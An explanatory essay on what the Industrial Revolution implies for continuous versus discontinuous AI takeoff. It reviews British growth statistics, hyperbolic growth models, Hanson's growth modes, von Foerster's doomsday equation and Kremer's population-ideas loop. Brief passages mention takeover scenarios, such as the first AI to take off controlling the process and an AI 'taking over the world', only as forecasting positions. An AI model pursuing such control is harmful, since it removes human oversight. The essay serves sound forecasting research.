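# The Industrial Revolution as evidence about continuous or discontinuous AI takeoff

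## The Industrial Revolution in numbers, and what is being argued about AI

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from an economy based on farmland, hand tools and muscle to one based on factories, machines and coal. It began in Britain, where its classic period runs from about 1760 to 1850, and spread over the following century to western Europe, the United States and Japan. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence often refer to it because it is the clearest case of new technology changing the growth of the world economy, and because we have far better statistics for it than for the arrival of farming. Some see it as part of a long, smooth acceleration, while others think the growth rate jumped to a new level and could jump again.

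### Britain, 1760 to 1850, and the countries that followed

The best-known inventions came in a few industries. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, and later the machines of Richard Arkwright and Samuel Crompton, let one worker spin many cotton threads at once. Abraham Darby had learned to smelt iron with coke instead of charcoal by 1709, and Henry Cort later found a cheaper way to refine the iron. James Watt cut the amount of coal a steam engine burned, and George Stephenson built locomotives. Before the spinning machines, British cotton makers could not have competed with Indian ones under free trade. By 1850 the county of Lancashire alone held about 46% of the world's spindles, according to *Industrialization* (2014) by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts.

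The economy as a whole changed much less. Crafts estimates that British output per head grew by 0.3 or 0.4% a year until 1830, and by 0.9% after that. For comparison, Stephen Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022) gives 1.5 to 2.0% a year as the normal rate for rich countries once Germany and Japan had recovered from the Second World War. Doubling times show the gap more clearly. A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double at its current growth rate, which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate.

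| Growth, % a year | Total output | Population | Output per head | Doubling time of output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1760–1800 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 174 years |
| Britain, 1800–1830 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 231 years |
| Britain, 1830–1860 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 77 years |
| Rich countries, after post-war recovery | – | – | 1.5–2.0 | 35–47 years |

At the British rates, total output rises a little more than fivefold over the full century, population a little more than threefold, and output per head by only about two thirds. Growth of 2% a year would have multiplied output per head by seven over the same period. Total factor productivity (output per unit of all measured inputs combined, a common measure of technology and efficiency) grew by 0.4% a year until 1830 and by 0.7% a year afterwards. Crafts concludes that Britain had no "take-off" of the kind the economist Walt Rostow described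 in 1960, in which investment surged, a few leading sectors drove growth in the rest of the economy, and overall growth rose sharply within a short time.

Much of the explanation is that the transformed trades were small. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4% of British workers, fewer than domestic service and distribution, and most services other than transport had changed little. Steam power also spread late. In 1830 Britain had only about 165,000 steam horsepower, and water still drove more of its industry. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after Watt's patent. The early low-pressure engines burned too much coal, and high-pressure engines did not become widespread until the second half of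 the nineteenth century.

The Industrial Revolution was new because output per head kept rising while the population grew quickly, rather than because it rose unusually fast. In Broadberry's longer series, output per head grew by 0.13% a year in England between 1086 and 1700, and by 0.48% a year in Britain between 1700 and 1870. But England had already managed 0.82% a year in the second half of the seventeenth century, slightly more than Britain's 0.74% in the first half of the nineteenth. England's population was shrinking slightly in the earlier period, which left more land and equipment for each person, while Britain's was growing by 1.34% a year in the later one. Growth also stopped reversing itself, and Broadberry attributes Britain's rise mainly to its bad years being rare and mild.

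Economic historians have not settled when growth began. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimate England's productivity from wages and population. They find no productivity growth before 1600, growth of about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Workers also left the land gradually. Agriculture's share of British employment was already down to 37% in 1759 and fell to 24% by 1851, while industry's share rose from 34% to 46%.

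Other countries then took up the same techniques. In figures that Crafts takes from Paul Bairoch, Britain's share of world industrial production rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880, then fell to 13.6% by 1913. Between 1750 and 1913 the American share rose from 0.1% to 32.0%, and China's fell from 32.8% to 3.6%. Between 1870 and 1913 output per head grew faster in the United States, Germany and Japan than in the United Kingdom, where it rose by 0.8% a year. Part of the reason is catch-up growth, in which a country behind the frontier can adopt methods that others have already paid to develop. By the start of the twentieth century the United States had the highest output per head. Britain's own growth was fastest between 1950 and 1973, two centuries after the spinning jenny, when output per head rose by an average of 2.4% a year.

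### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time stays fixed. An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles every 35 years, whatever its size. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The researcher David Roodman gives a compact formula for both, in a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. Write *y* for output and *g* for its growth rate. Then

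g = s · y^B

where *s* is a constant. If B is zero, the size of the economy drops out and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as output rises, and each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. With B equal to 1, that means half as long.

Take two economies of size 1, both of which need 100 years for their first doubling:

| Size of economy | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, hyperbolic (B = 1) | Length of that hyperbolic doubling |
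|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 years |
| 4 | 200 | 150 | 50 years |
| 8 | 300 | 175 | 25 years |
| 16 | 400 | 187.5 | 12.5 years |
| 32 | 500 | 193.75 | 6.25 years |

The hyperbolic doublings (100 years, then 50, then 25 and so on) add up to 200 years, so the formula predicts infinite output in year 200. A smaller B delays this but doesn't prevent it. With B at 0.5, output reaches infinity in year 341. No real economy will do this. New methods take time to spread, and factors the formula leaves out, such as natural resources, eventually matter, so by the time the formula predicts infinite output, it no longer describes the economy.

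The first row matters more for history. The two economies are the same size at the start and end of the first hundred years, and even at the halfway point they differ by only about 6%. Data on the distant past are very rough, so it would be hard to tell the two apart.

The same terms can describe gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. According to Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, GWP doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, reaching $74 trillion in 1990 dollars. That is growth of about 3.7% a year.

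### Takeoff: how fast, and how smooth

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In a continuous takeoff, each advance comes after slightly weaker AI has already had slightly smaller effects. In a discontinuous takeoff, AI's capability or impact jumps far above its earlier trend, with little in between.

Many writers call a continuous takeoff "slow" or "soft" and a discontinuous one "fast" or "hard". This causes confusion because the words seem to describe how long a takeoff lasts, and only sometimes do. The research group AI Impacts reports that a fast takeoff usually means one lasting minutes to days, and adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Under a different test, proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling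 in four years before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, five times the pace of 2000 to 2019 and far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The test still counts this as slow because it comes before the even faster growth of a one-year doubling.

How many years a change takes is a separate question from whether it jumps above its trend. The hyperbolic economy in the table grows fast, eventually doubling in six years and then in three, but its growth is continuous because the curve has no break. If a country's output per head had grown by 0.1% a year for centuries, and the rate then rose to 1% within a decade and stayed there, the growth rate would have jumped tenfold. Output per head would still take 70 years to double, and many people could live through the change without noticing it.

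That second case appears as a step on a graph of the growth rate but only as a bend on a graph of output, so whether it counts as a discontinuity depends on which one is plotted. The choice between one industry and the whole economy matters just as much. A historian would see an upheaval in Lancashire cotton but a century of modest progress in British output per head.

People care about the answer because it affects how they prepare. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that if takeoff is very quick, whoever has the first AI to take off controls the process, and the priority is to get the technical details right ahead of time. It adds that the slower the takeoff, the more useful it is to build the capacity to steer governments and companies as new technologies arrive.

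### Who uses the event for what

AI forecasters do not agree on how to interpret the Industrial Revolution. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) lists several analyses relevant to this question, but the organisation states that it has no considered view on it.

The economist Robin Hanson divides history into growth modes, long eras of hunting, farming and industry that each had a roughly constant growth rate. In this account, industry brought a new and much faster mode, and another could follow. AI Impacts points out that, on this view, growth would be slower than a hyperbolic curve predicts for as long as the present mode lasts, and might then become substantially faster. Hanson shares something with both camps on AI, because his growth rate jumps between modes, but he has also expected AI to arrive gradually across a whole economy,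 much as farming and industry did.

Roodman and Christiano both see a continuing acceleration. Roodman fits a single hyperbolic curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, and on his graph the farming and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a long rise, though he also finds that nineteenth-century growth was faster than the curve predicts. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, applies a similar view to AI. He argues that before anybody builds a very powerful system, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world.

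Growth economists mostly take the Industrial Revolution as evidence that new technologies raise productivity slowly. They class steam, electricity and computers as general purpose technologies, which have many uses and raise productivity throughout the economy, but only after firms and industries reorganise around them. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, includes AI in this group and cites the finding that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830. He allows that AI may work faster, since computers raised productivity sooner and by more than early steam did, but he does not take that as support for the most optimistic growth forecasts.

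Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing theorist of AI risk, doubts that any of this offers much protection. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, an account of a September 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, describes how Yudkowsky's side views the arrival of human-level AI as a phase change, while Christiano expects years of wild economic growth beforehand. Yudkowsky does not deny that people can usually draw a smooth curve through a revolution afterwards. They can do so because by then they know which quantity to graph, and the people who lived through it did not.

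## Long-run growth as a sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper he revised until December 2000, Hanson (1998) tried to describe two million years of world output with a few exponential curves. Three were enough, one for each growth mode, provided they were combined in the right way. He then used the gaps between the modes to guess at a fourth.

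Nobody measured world output before the last century or two, so the economic historian Brad DeLong estimated it from population. Among people who live near subsistence, extra output mostly turns into extra people, so population growth gives a rough idea of output per head. In the May 2000 version of the paper, Hanson used DeLong's series from 10,000 BC onwards. For earlier times, he replaced some forty-year-old guesses with two newer estimates from a study of human genetics. These put the population at about ten thousand two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Nearly all of the 54 data points in the combined series fall in the last half a percent of the period, so very few support the hunting mode.

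### Adding up exponentials

Hanson first tried modeling total output as the sum of each activity's output. Suppose hunting output doubles every 250,000 years, while farming output starts out tiny and doubles every 900 years. For a long time, farming makes no visible difference to the total. Once it overtakes hunting, the total grows at farming's much faster rate, even though neither activity has sped up.

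He needed four terms to match the record this way. For comparison, he also listed the growth of animal brains, since a human economy could not begin until brains reached human size.

| Term | Doubling time | When it became the largest term | Speed-up over the term before | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size (for comparison) | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
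| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 150-fold | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 270-fold | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15-fold | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4-fold | over 6.3 |

The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best single hyperbolic curve. But Hanson could not match the term with the 58-year doubling time to any era. It seemed to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a sum of exponentials can produce.

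### The CES formula and the smoother transition

So he replaced the sum with a CES function. The letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution, and economists use the formula to combine inputs that can replace each other more or less easily. For an old mode of size *x* and a new one of size *y*, it is

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power *a* controls how the two interact:

- With *a* = 1 the formula is just x + y. Old and new sit side by side and ignore each other.
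- With a very large *a* it picks out whichever is bigger. The economy switches to the new mode at the instant it pulls ahead, as if the two were perfect substitutes.
- With *a* close to 0 it behaves like a product. Each mode makes the other more valuable, both keep contributing to growth, and the transition drags on almost for ever. (Hanson writes the limit as x times y, whose growth rate would be the sum of the two rates. Strictly, the growth rate tends to their average, but he is right about the slowness.)

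If *x* and *y* are both 100, the formula gives 200 when *a* is 1, about 133 when *a* is 2.4 (Hanson's estimate for farming), and about 160,000 when *a* is 0.094 (his estimate for industry).

| Mode | Doubling time | When it overtakes the old mode | Speed-up | Doublings of output it added | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size (for comparison) | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 | – |
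| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

Using three modes instead of four terms reduced the average error slightly, to 1.7%. Hanson interpreted the powers in terms of economic history. Farming mostly replaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and workers. Industry complemented farming, since better farming freed workers for the factories and farms adopted industrial techniques. In his account, the transition to industry was therefore smoother than the transition to farming.

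"Smoother" needs some care here. Under the CES formula, the growth rate of the whole is a weighted average of the old rate and the new one:

g = (1 − w) · g_old + w · g_new, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The weight *w* rises from 0 to 1 as the new mode outgrows the old. With the fitted numbers, it takes about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% for farming and about 430 years for industry. The transition to industry was smoother only relative to the new mode's doubling time, since 430 years is nearly seventy industrial doublings, while 2,400 years is less than three farming doublings. With *a* equal to 1, industry's weight would have taken only 40 years to go from 10% to 90%.

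The same arithmetic shows how gradual the industrial acceleration looks in this model. World output doubles in about 96 years at the growth rate of 1750, 27 years at the rate of 1900 and 14 years at the rate of 2000. Even the best-known model of separate growth modes, then, shows no sudden break in world output during the Industrial Revolution.

In the model, the industrial mode does not overtake the old one until 2020. This puzzled the computer scientist Hal Finney, who saw a draft in March 2000. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Finney (2000) asked whether the world's farms could really still be producing more than its factories, and doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years. In his reply, Hanson (2000) pointed out that growth midway through a transition runs at only about half its eventual pace, so a doubling time of 15 years since about 1950 fitted the model.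 He had no ready answer to the question about farms. In the paper, he concedes that the labels cannot be taken literally, and that much of today's non-farming economy must count as part of the "old" mode.

Hanson's defence makes the model easier to check, because it implies that growth should have kept rising after 2000. The fitted numbers imply that world output would grow by about 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2019 and double in roughly 13 years, but in Roodman's figures doubling took 19 years. Part of the gap arises because DeLong's preferred series includes an extra factor of four for improvements in product quality since 1800. If spread evenly, that factor adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, which accounts for less than half of the gap.

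A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6% a year. Neither the world economy nor Britain, where industry began, has ever grown that fast. Countries industrialised at different times, which would make a sharp change look more gradual in the world total and might explain part of the late date. But if industry were a sector growing at a fixed 11.6% wherever it started, Britain should have reached that rate long ago. Its output per head never averaged more than 2.4% growth a year in any of the periods that economic historians usually compare.

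Hanson looked for something that had been growing at the new rate all along, and the best candidate he found was science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double, and the number of American engineers doubled every 10 years. He suggested, "though only weakly", that the industrial mode is a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists who write things down, whereas farming had spread through the slow movement of seeds and tools. On this reading, a new mode can be visible long before it affects total output, if one knows where to look.

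### From past ratios to a doubling time of weeks

The forecast needs one assumption, that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones in how much faster the new mode is. Each past speed-up then serves as a sample of what the next one might be. Hanson took the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years and divided it by each of the three:

- by 144, the step from farming to industry, which gives 2.3 weeks;
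- by 246, the step from hunting to farming, which gives 1.3 weeks;
- by 152, the step from brain growth to hunting, which gives 2.1 weeks.

Hanson called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision comes from the choice of model. The same procedure on the plain sum of four exponentials gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Hanson preferred the CES version, which had the same number of free parameters and a total squared error 8.5% smaller. That is a small difference in fit on which to choose a doubling time of a fortnight over one of four years.

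To estimate when the next growth mode would begin, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when he published them. If it lasted for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode would begin in 2072. A different way of counting doublings gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. The sum-of-exponentials model gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

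Hanson also tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and predicting how much world output would grow over the following century. The four-term sum, which he set aside, predicted 35-fold growth, against an actual 37-fold. The CES model, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial transition in 2060 rather than 2020, though its estimate of the final doubling time hardly changed (6.4 years against 6.3). He concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than timing. The test does not bear on the main claim, because the industrial acceleration was already in the data by 1900. The models had to project a change that was under way, which is much easier than predicting a mode that has not appeared.

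A harder test would be to make the same forecast from the farming era. Dividing farming's 909-year doubling time by each of the two earlier speed-ups predicts that the next mode would double in about 4 or 6 years. This is close to the fitted 6.3 years for industry, but far from the 15 years or so that the world economy has actually taken to double. If farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, industry would have taken over around the year 3200.

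Hanson illustrated a new transition with an example that starts in 2041, a date chosen only for illustration, and has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same CES power as the industrial transition. In 2040 the growth rate exceeds its usual level by less than 0.4% of that level, too little to notice, and in 2041 by 6%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. The low CES power stretched the industrial transition over centuries, but here the weight *w* goes from 10% to 90% in about three years because the new mode is so much faster.

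Hanson gave a year-by-year version in a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) passed on to a mailing list:

| Year | Growth of the world economy |
|---|---|
| 2040 | 6% |
| 2041 | 6%, plus about as much as a normal fluctuation |
| 2042 | 8% |
| 2043 | 14% |
| 2044 | 50% |
| 2045 | 150% |
| 2046 | 500% |

These numbers come from a smooth formula in which each year's growth builds on the last, but the transition would still count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. The first one-year doubling begins around the middle of 2044, and the economy grows by only about 70% in the four years before that, short of the full doubling that the test requires for a slow takeoff. Even a continuous transition can leave people only about two years between the first unusual growth statistic and the upheaval.

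### How the forecast changed between versions

Hanson's estimates changed considerably, which suggests that the data constrain them only loosely. When he first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998, he expected a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

The draft of Hanson's paper that Finney quoted in March 2000 used older guesses about early population. It had two growth modes before farming, the first with a doubling time of 1.37 million years and the second with one of 130,000 years. By May, Hanson had replaced both with a single hunting mode that doubled every 224,000 years. The speed-up from hunting to farming rose from 143-fold to 246-fold, entirely because he had changed a few population estimates for the deep past. The figures for farming and industry barely changed, and the overtaking date moved only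 from 2019 to 2020.

Between May and December 2000, Hanson kept the same model structure of four exponentials or three CES modes, with industry complementing farming, but he shortened the projected doubling time and made his claims more cautious. In May, he wrote in the abstract of doubling times "measured in weeks, not years", and in the text that the world economy would "likely" see such a change within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In December, as quoted in Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, he wrote that the world "could" see the change, with a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". In the new abstract, he wrote of days instead of weeks and added that the evidence only "weakly suggests" any of this.

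| Hanson's forecast | When the next mode arrives | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | within about 50 years | one month to four years |
| May 2000 | likely within a century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| December 2000 | possibly within a century | about two weeks or less |
| 2004 | within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |
| 2008 | overdue, or around 2075 | a week to a month |

The 2008 figures come from *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum, and are slightly inconsistent. He starts from the observed doubling time of 15 years and speeds it up by 60 to 250 times, which gives three weeks to three months. His range of "a week to a month" must instead come from the six-year doubling time that the CES model predicts for a finished industrial mode.

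The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* uses the same figures but assumes that the speed-up from one growth mode to the next will keep shrinking. The speed-up fell from 250-fold for farming to 60-fold for industry, and the paper projects 15-fold for the next mode, which gives a doubling time of one year. The data don't favour a constant ratio over a shrinking one, because only two ratios remain once brain size is excluded.

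### Little warning, and a smooth path to it

Hanson defended the approach in a 2008 blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*, using a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. An inside view builds a forecast from the details of the case at hand, while an outside view looks at how similar cases turned out. Most writing about a future "singularity" (an overwhelming break with earlier trends) takes the inside view and imagines in detail how the machines will come about. Hanson thinks people forget how quickly errors accumulate in such stories. His outside view is a history of steady growth broken by rare transitions, in which faster modes "appeared with little warning". He counts perhaps four transitions so far: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. On this view, the next transition would take a few years at most.

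Hanson's Spectrum article measures transitions against the old mode's pace, which makes "little warning" consistent with a fit in which industry took centuries to emerge. Each transition took much less time than the old economy needed to double. The industrial transition's four centuries were about half the farming economy's doubling time. By the same measure, a transition out of the industrial mode would be over within a few years.

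The post also holds that a new mode would change the growth rate "rather than capabilities directly". Unlike people who expect a sudden leap by one machine, Hanson forecasts a jump in the growth of the whole economy, with no single party leaping ahead. He finds that early adopters of new modes have gained less of an advantage each time, and expects the next transition to produce only moderate inequality, not an AI in a basement taking over the world.

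Hanson accepts that the world economy should normally grow more smoothly than anything else, because it has more interacting parts than any other man-made system and even a spectacular improvement in one part does little for the whole. He could not find the effect of any single invention in the figures for world output from 1950 to 2003, despite all the new technology of that period. Farming, energy, transport and communications each make up only a small share of a rich economy, so a breakthrough confined to one of them would not be enough to start a new growth mode.

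Labour is the exception, because wages take about two thirds of income. Hanson compares the tasks in an economy to a landscape with a sea that rises as machines improve. Machines do the tasks under water and people do the rest. So far, automating each task has mostly raised the value of the remaining human work. But if much of the land is a plateau, the last small rise in the water would flood nearly all of it at once. Growth would then speed up because factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and train children, the cost of those workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and a larger computer industry would improve its products faster. This would happen even if machines were no cleverer than people and improved slowly, as long as they could do most mental tasks about as well.

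He expected machines to become able to do many tasks at about the same time through brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a copy of it on a computer. The copy would be about as good as a person at almost everything. The economic argument applies equally well to other kinds of AI, but it depends on machines reaching many tasks at about the same time. If they reach different tasks at very different times, the same improvement in machines produces a long series of small changes.

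In his later comments on AI research, Hanson put even more weight on gradual progress. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that innovation isn't very "lumpy", meaning that only a small part of it arrives in a few big pieces. His evidence was that the most cited papers in any field receive only a small part of its citations, and that the best locomotive available has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but one in line with the previous seventy years of computing. He concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away and unlikely to come without much warning. Progress since then makes a century look far too long, but his argument about lumpiness doesn't depend on that estimate, because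 many small advances can follow one another quickly.

He thinks that AI itself will improve in small steps and that the economy will then accelerate very sharply. These views are consistent if the plateau exists. They also imply that he could not infer much about how abruptly output will grow from smooth progress in the laboratory or in any one industry.

### What the fits can support

The model has eight free parameters. A sum of four exponentials needs four starting sizes and four growth rates, and the CES version replaces one exponential with two powers. With this many parameters, a close fit to 54 points is not surprising, particularly when many of the points are estimates. In his comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complains that almost everyone in this debate, including Hanson, fails to measure quality of fit systematically. Without an explicit account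 of how noisy the data are, one can't tell whether an error of 1.7% is good, or whether a simpler curve with a larger error would be better.

The forecast rests on even less evidence, at most three speed-ups. One compares the growth of brains with the growth of human populations, and Hanson admits that brain size does not translate very directly into output. The speed-up from hunting to farming changed by 70% when he revised a few prehistoric numbers. The three figures in the table are close, at 152, 246 and 144, but the last, for industry, uses a final growth rate that the world has not reached. With the observed 15-year doubling time, it falls to about 60. In the 2004 essay Hanson added the expansion of the universe as an earlier mode. It fits the speed-ups fairly well, since the largest brains doubled about 300 times faster than the distance between galaxies, but it doesn't fit the timing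 at all, because the universe has barely completed one doubling.

In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson proposes that the farming transition was about as smooth as the industrial one. He suggests that growth sped up gradually from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago, much as it did for industry between 1600 and 1900. He cites archaeologists who had found stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later villages. This evidence supports a different model from the one he fitted in 2000, in which farming took over within a few thousand years and industry was still only halfway there in 2020.

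The model mostly lacks an explanation for the pattern. Hanson suggests that a new mode needs the economy to reach a certain size or density first, so farming was not possible until there were enough hunters, nor industry until there were enough farmers. This would explain why a mode has to wait, but not why each should be a hundred or more times faster than the last, which the forecast that the economy will double in weeks depends on. Karnofsky, who is sympathetic, finds no strong reason to expect the modes to follow any particular pattern, and accepts the extrapolation only as a reasonable best guess about what happens if they do.

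Hanson's estimates are usually less extreme when he reasons from causes instead. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he models growth through the supply and demand for investment, and finds that past trends would bring a fast mode in about a century and a half. A single technology could bring it sooner only by greatly raising the return on investment across the world. Finney quoted the paper's conclusion that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even something as useful as the computer, and wondered how Hanson reconciled it with doubling times of a week or two. The 2004 essay replies in effect that machines able to do almost all human work are a different case, and that with such machines, simple growth models allow a doubling time of a month or less. But one worked example in Hanson's paper on growth with machine intelligence has the economy growing by 45% a year,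 ten times its normal rate, which would double output every 18 months.

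## Long-run growth as a single accelerating curve

Hanson described past growth with three modes, but other researchers have fitted a single curve to the whole record since farming began. On that curve, the Industrial Revolution is part of an acceleration that was already thousands of years old. These researchers first fitted curves to population and later to output.

### A population formula that reached infinity in 2026

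In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected about two dozen estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found a short formula that matched them with a typical error of 7%:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

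Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity.

In most species, growth slows as numbers rise because crowding increases competition for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a larger human population would grow faster, because people can communicate and cooperate against hunger and other hazards. They pointed out that the formula had held through several technological revolutions. They also claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

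*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) lists estimates of world population up to 1990, which can be used to check the formula. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives the figure for 2023.

| Year | Formula, billions of people | Estimated population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
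| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 |

The formula did well for thirty years after its publication and then failed completely. The predicted date has now passed, and the population was about 8.3 billion as it approached, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Von Foerster had not expected the prediction to come true. The date, 13 November, was his birthday, and Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that he meant it tongue in cheek. He wanted to show that a fixed formula is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to persuade people to limit population growth before environmental limits did.

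### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group had a curve and a rough intuition about cooperation. Kremer supplied an economic mechanism, which needs only two assumptions.

One assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. Suppose the amount of land is fixed and output is *A* · *p*^*a*, where *A* is the level of technology and *p* is the number of people. Because *a* is less than 1, output per head falls as more people share the land. Kremer assumes that the population grows until output per head is back at the level where births just balance deaths. If *a* is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

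The other assumption is about ideas. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number can use the idea of a plough. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population.

Together these make a loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people. Population grows in step with technology, and technology grows at a rate proportional to population, so the growth rate of population must be proportional to its size.

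The relevant population is everyone who can exchange ideas, so Kremer's theory doesn't imply that large countries grow faster than small ones. His example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use techniques from all over the world.

Kremer tested this on 37 periods since one million BC. Each additional billion people went with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin. The early population figures are mostly guesses, and whoever made them may have had a smooth curve in mind. Kremer argues that any bias ran the other way, because his main source describes population as jumping after great inventions and then levelling off. He also has evidence that doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. Among societies that had no contact with each other, those with more land, and so more people to begin with, made faster technological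 progress.

The mechanism can also account for ideas getting harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population. Growth then accelerates more slowly, but population still goes to infinity in finite time.

In the fuller version of the model, population takes time to respond to better technology. While technology improves slowly, population growth keeps pace and people get little richer. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, output per head starts to rise. The Industrial Revolution therefore fits on the curve without any change in the underlying process, and the model is consistent with Britain's combination of rising output per head and fast population growth.

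### Solving the growth law

Kremer's simple model is the hyperbolic law g = s · Y^B with B = 1 and Y as population instead of output. The growth rate is then sY, so the population increases by sY² per year.

It is easiest to solve this by following 1/Y instead of Y. When Y rises by sY² a year, 1/Y falls by exactly s a year, whatever the size of the economy. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date. Call it T. Then

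1/Y = s · (T − t), so Y = 1 / (s · (T − t))

Y doubles when 1/Y halves, which happens once half the time remaining before T has passed. The next doubling takes half of the time that is left, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

The solution also gives a way to find T from the growth rate. Since g equals sY, it also equals 1/(T − t), so the time left until T is 1/g. An economy on this curve that is growing by 2% a year is 50 years from T. For other values of B, the time left is 1/(B · g).

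Von Foerster's formula is almost exactly the B = 1 solution, with an exponent of 0.99 instead of 1. Kremer's slope of 0.52 percentage points per billion people implies a numerator of about 191 billion, compared with von Foerster's 179 billion. The two used different data and methods, though much of the agreement must come from the last few centuries, when population was large enough to determine the slope.

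World output seems to accelerate less sharply. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses DeLong's estimates, finds that each time the economy doubled in size, the amount it added each year grew by a factor of between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which puts B between 0.5 and 0.75. At a constant percentage growth rate, that amount would only double. The date at which the fitted curve reaches infinity depends on which centuries are fitted. It falls between 1700 and 2000 for data from the first five centuries AD, about 2100 for the next five, and in the late twentieth century for 1300 to 1950.

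### Roodman's simulated histories

Roodman's model, which he built for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, treats the acceleration as a process subject to random shocks. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with a world product of $1.6 billion, based on 4 million people each living on $400 a year in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

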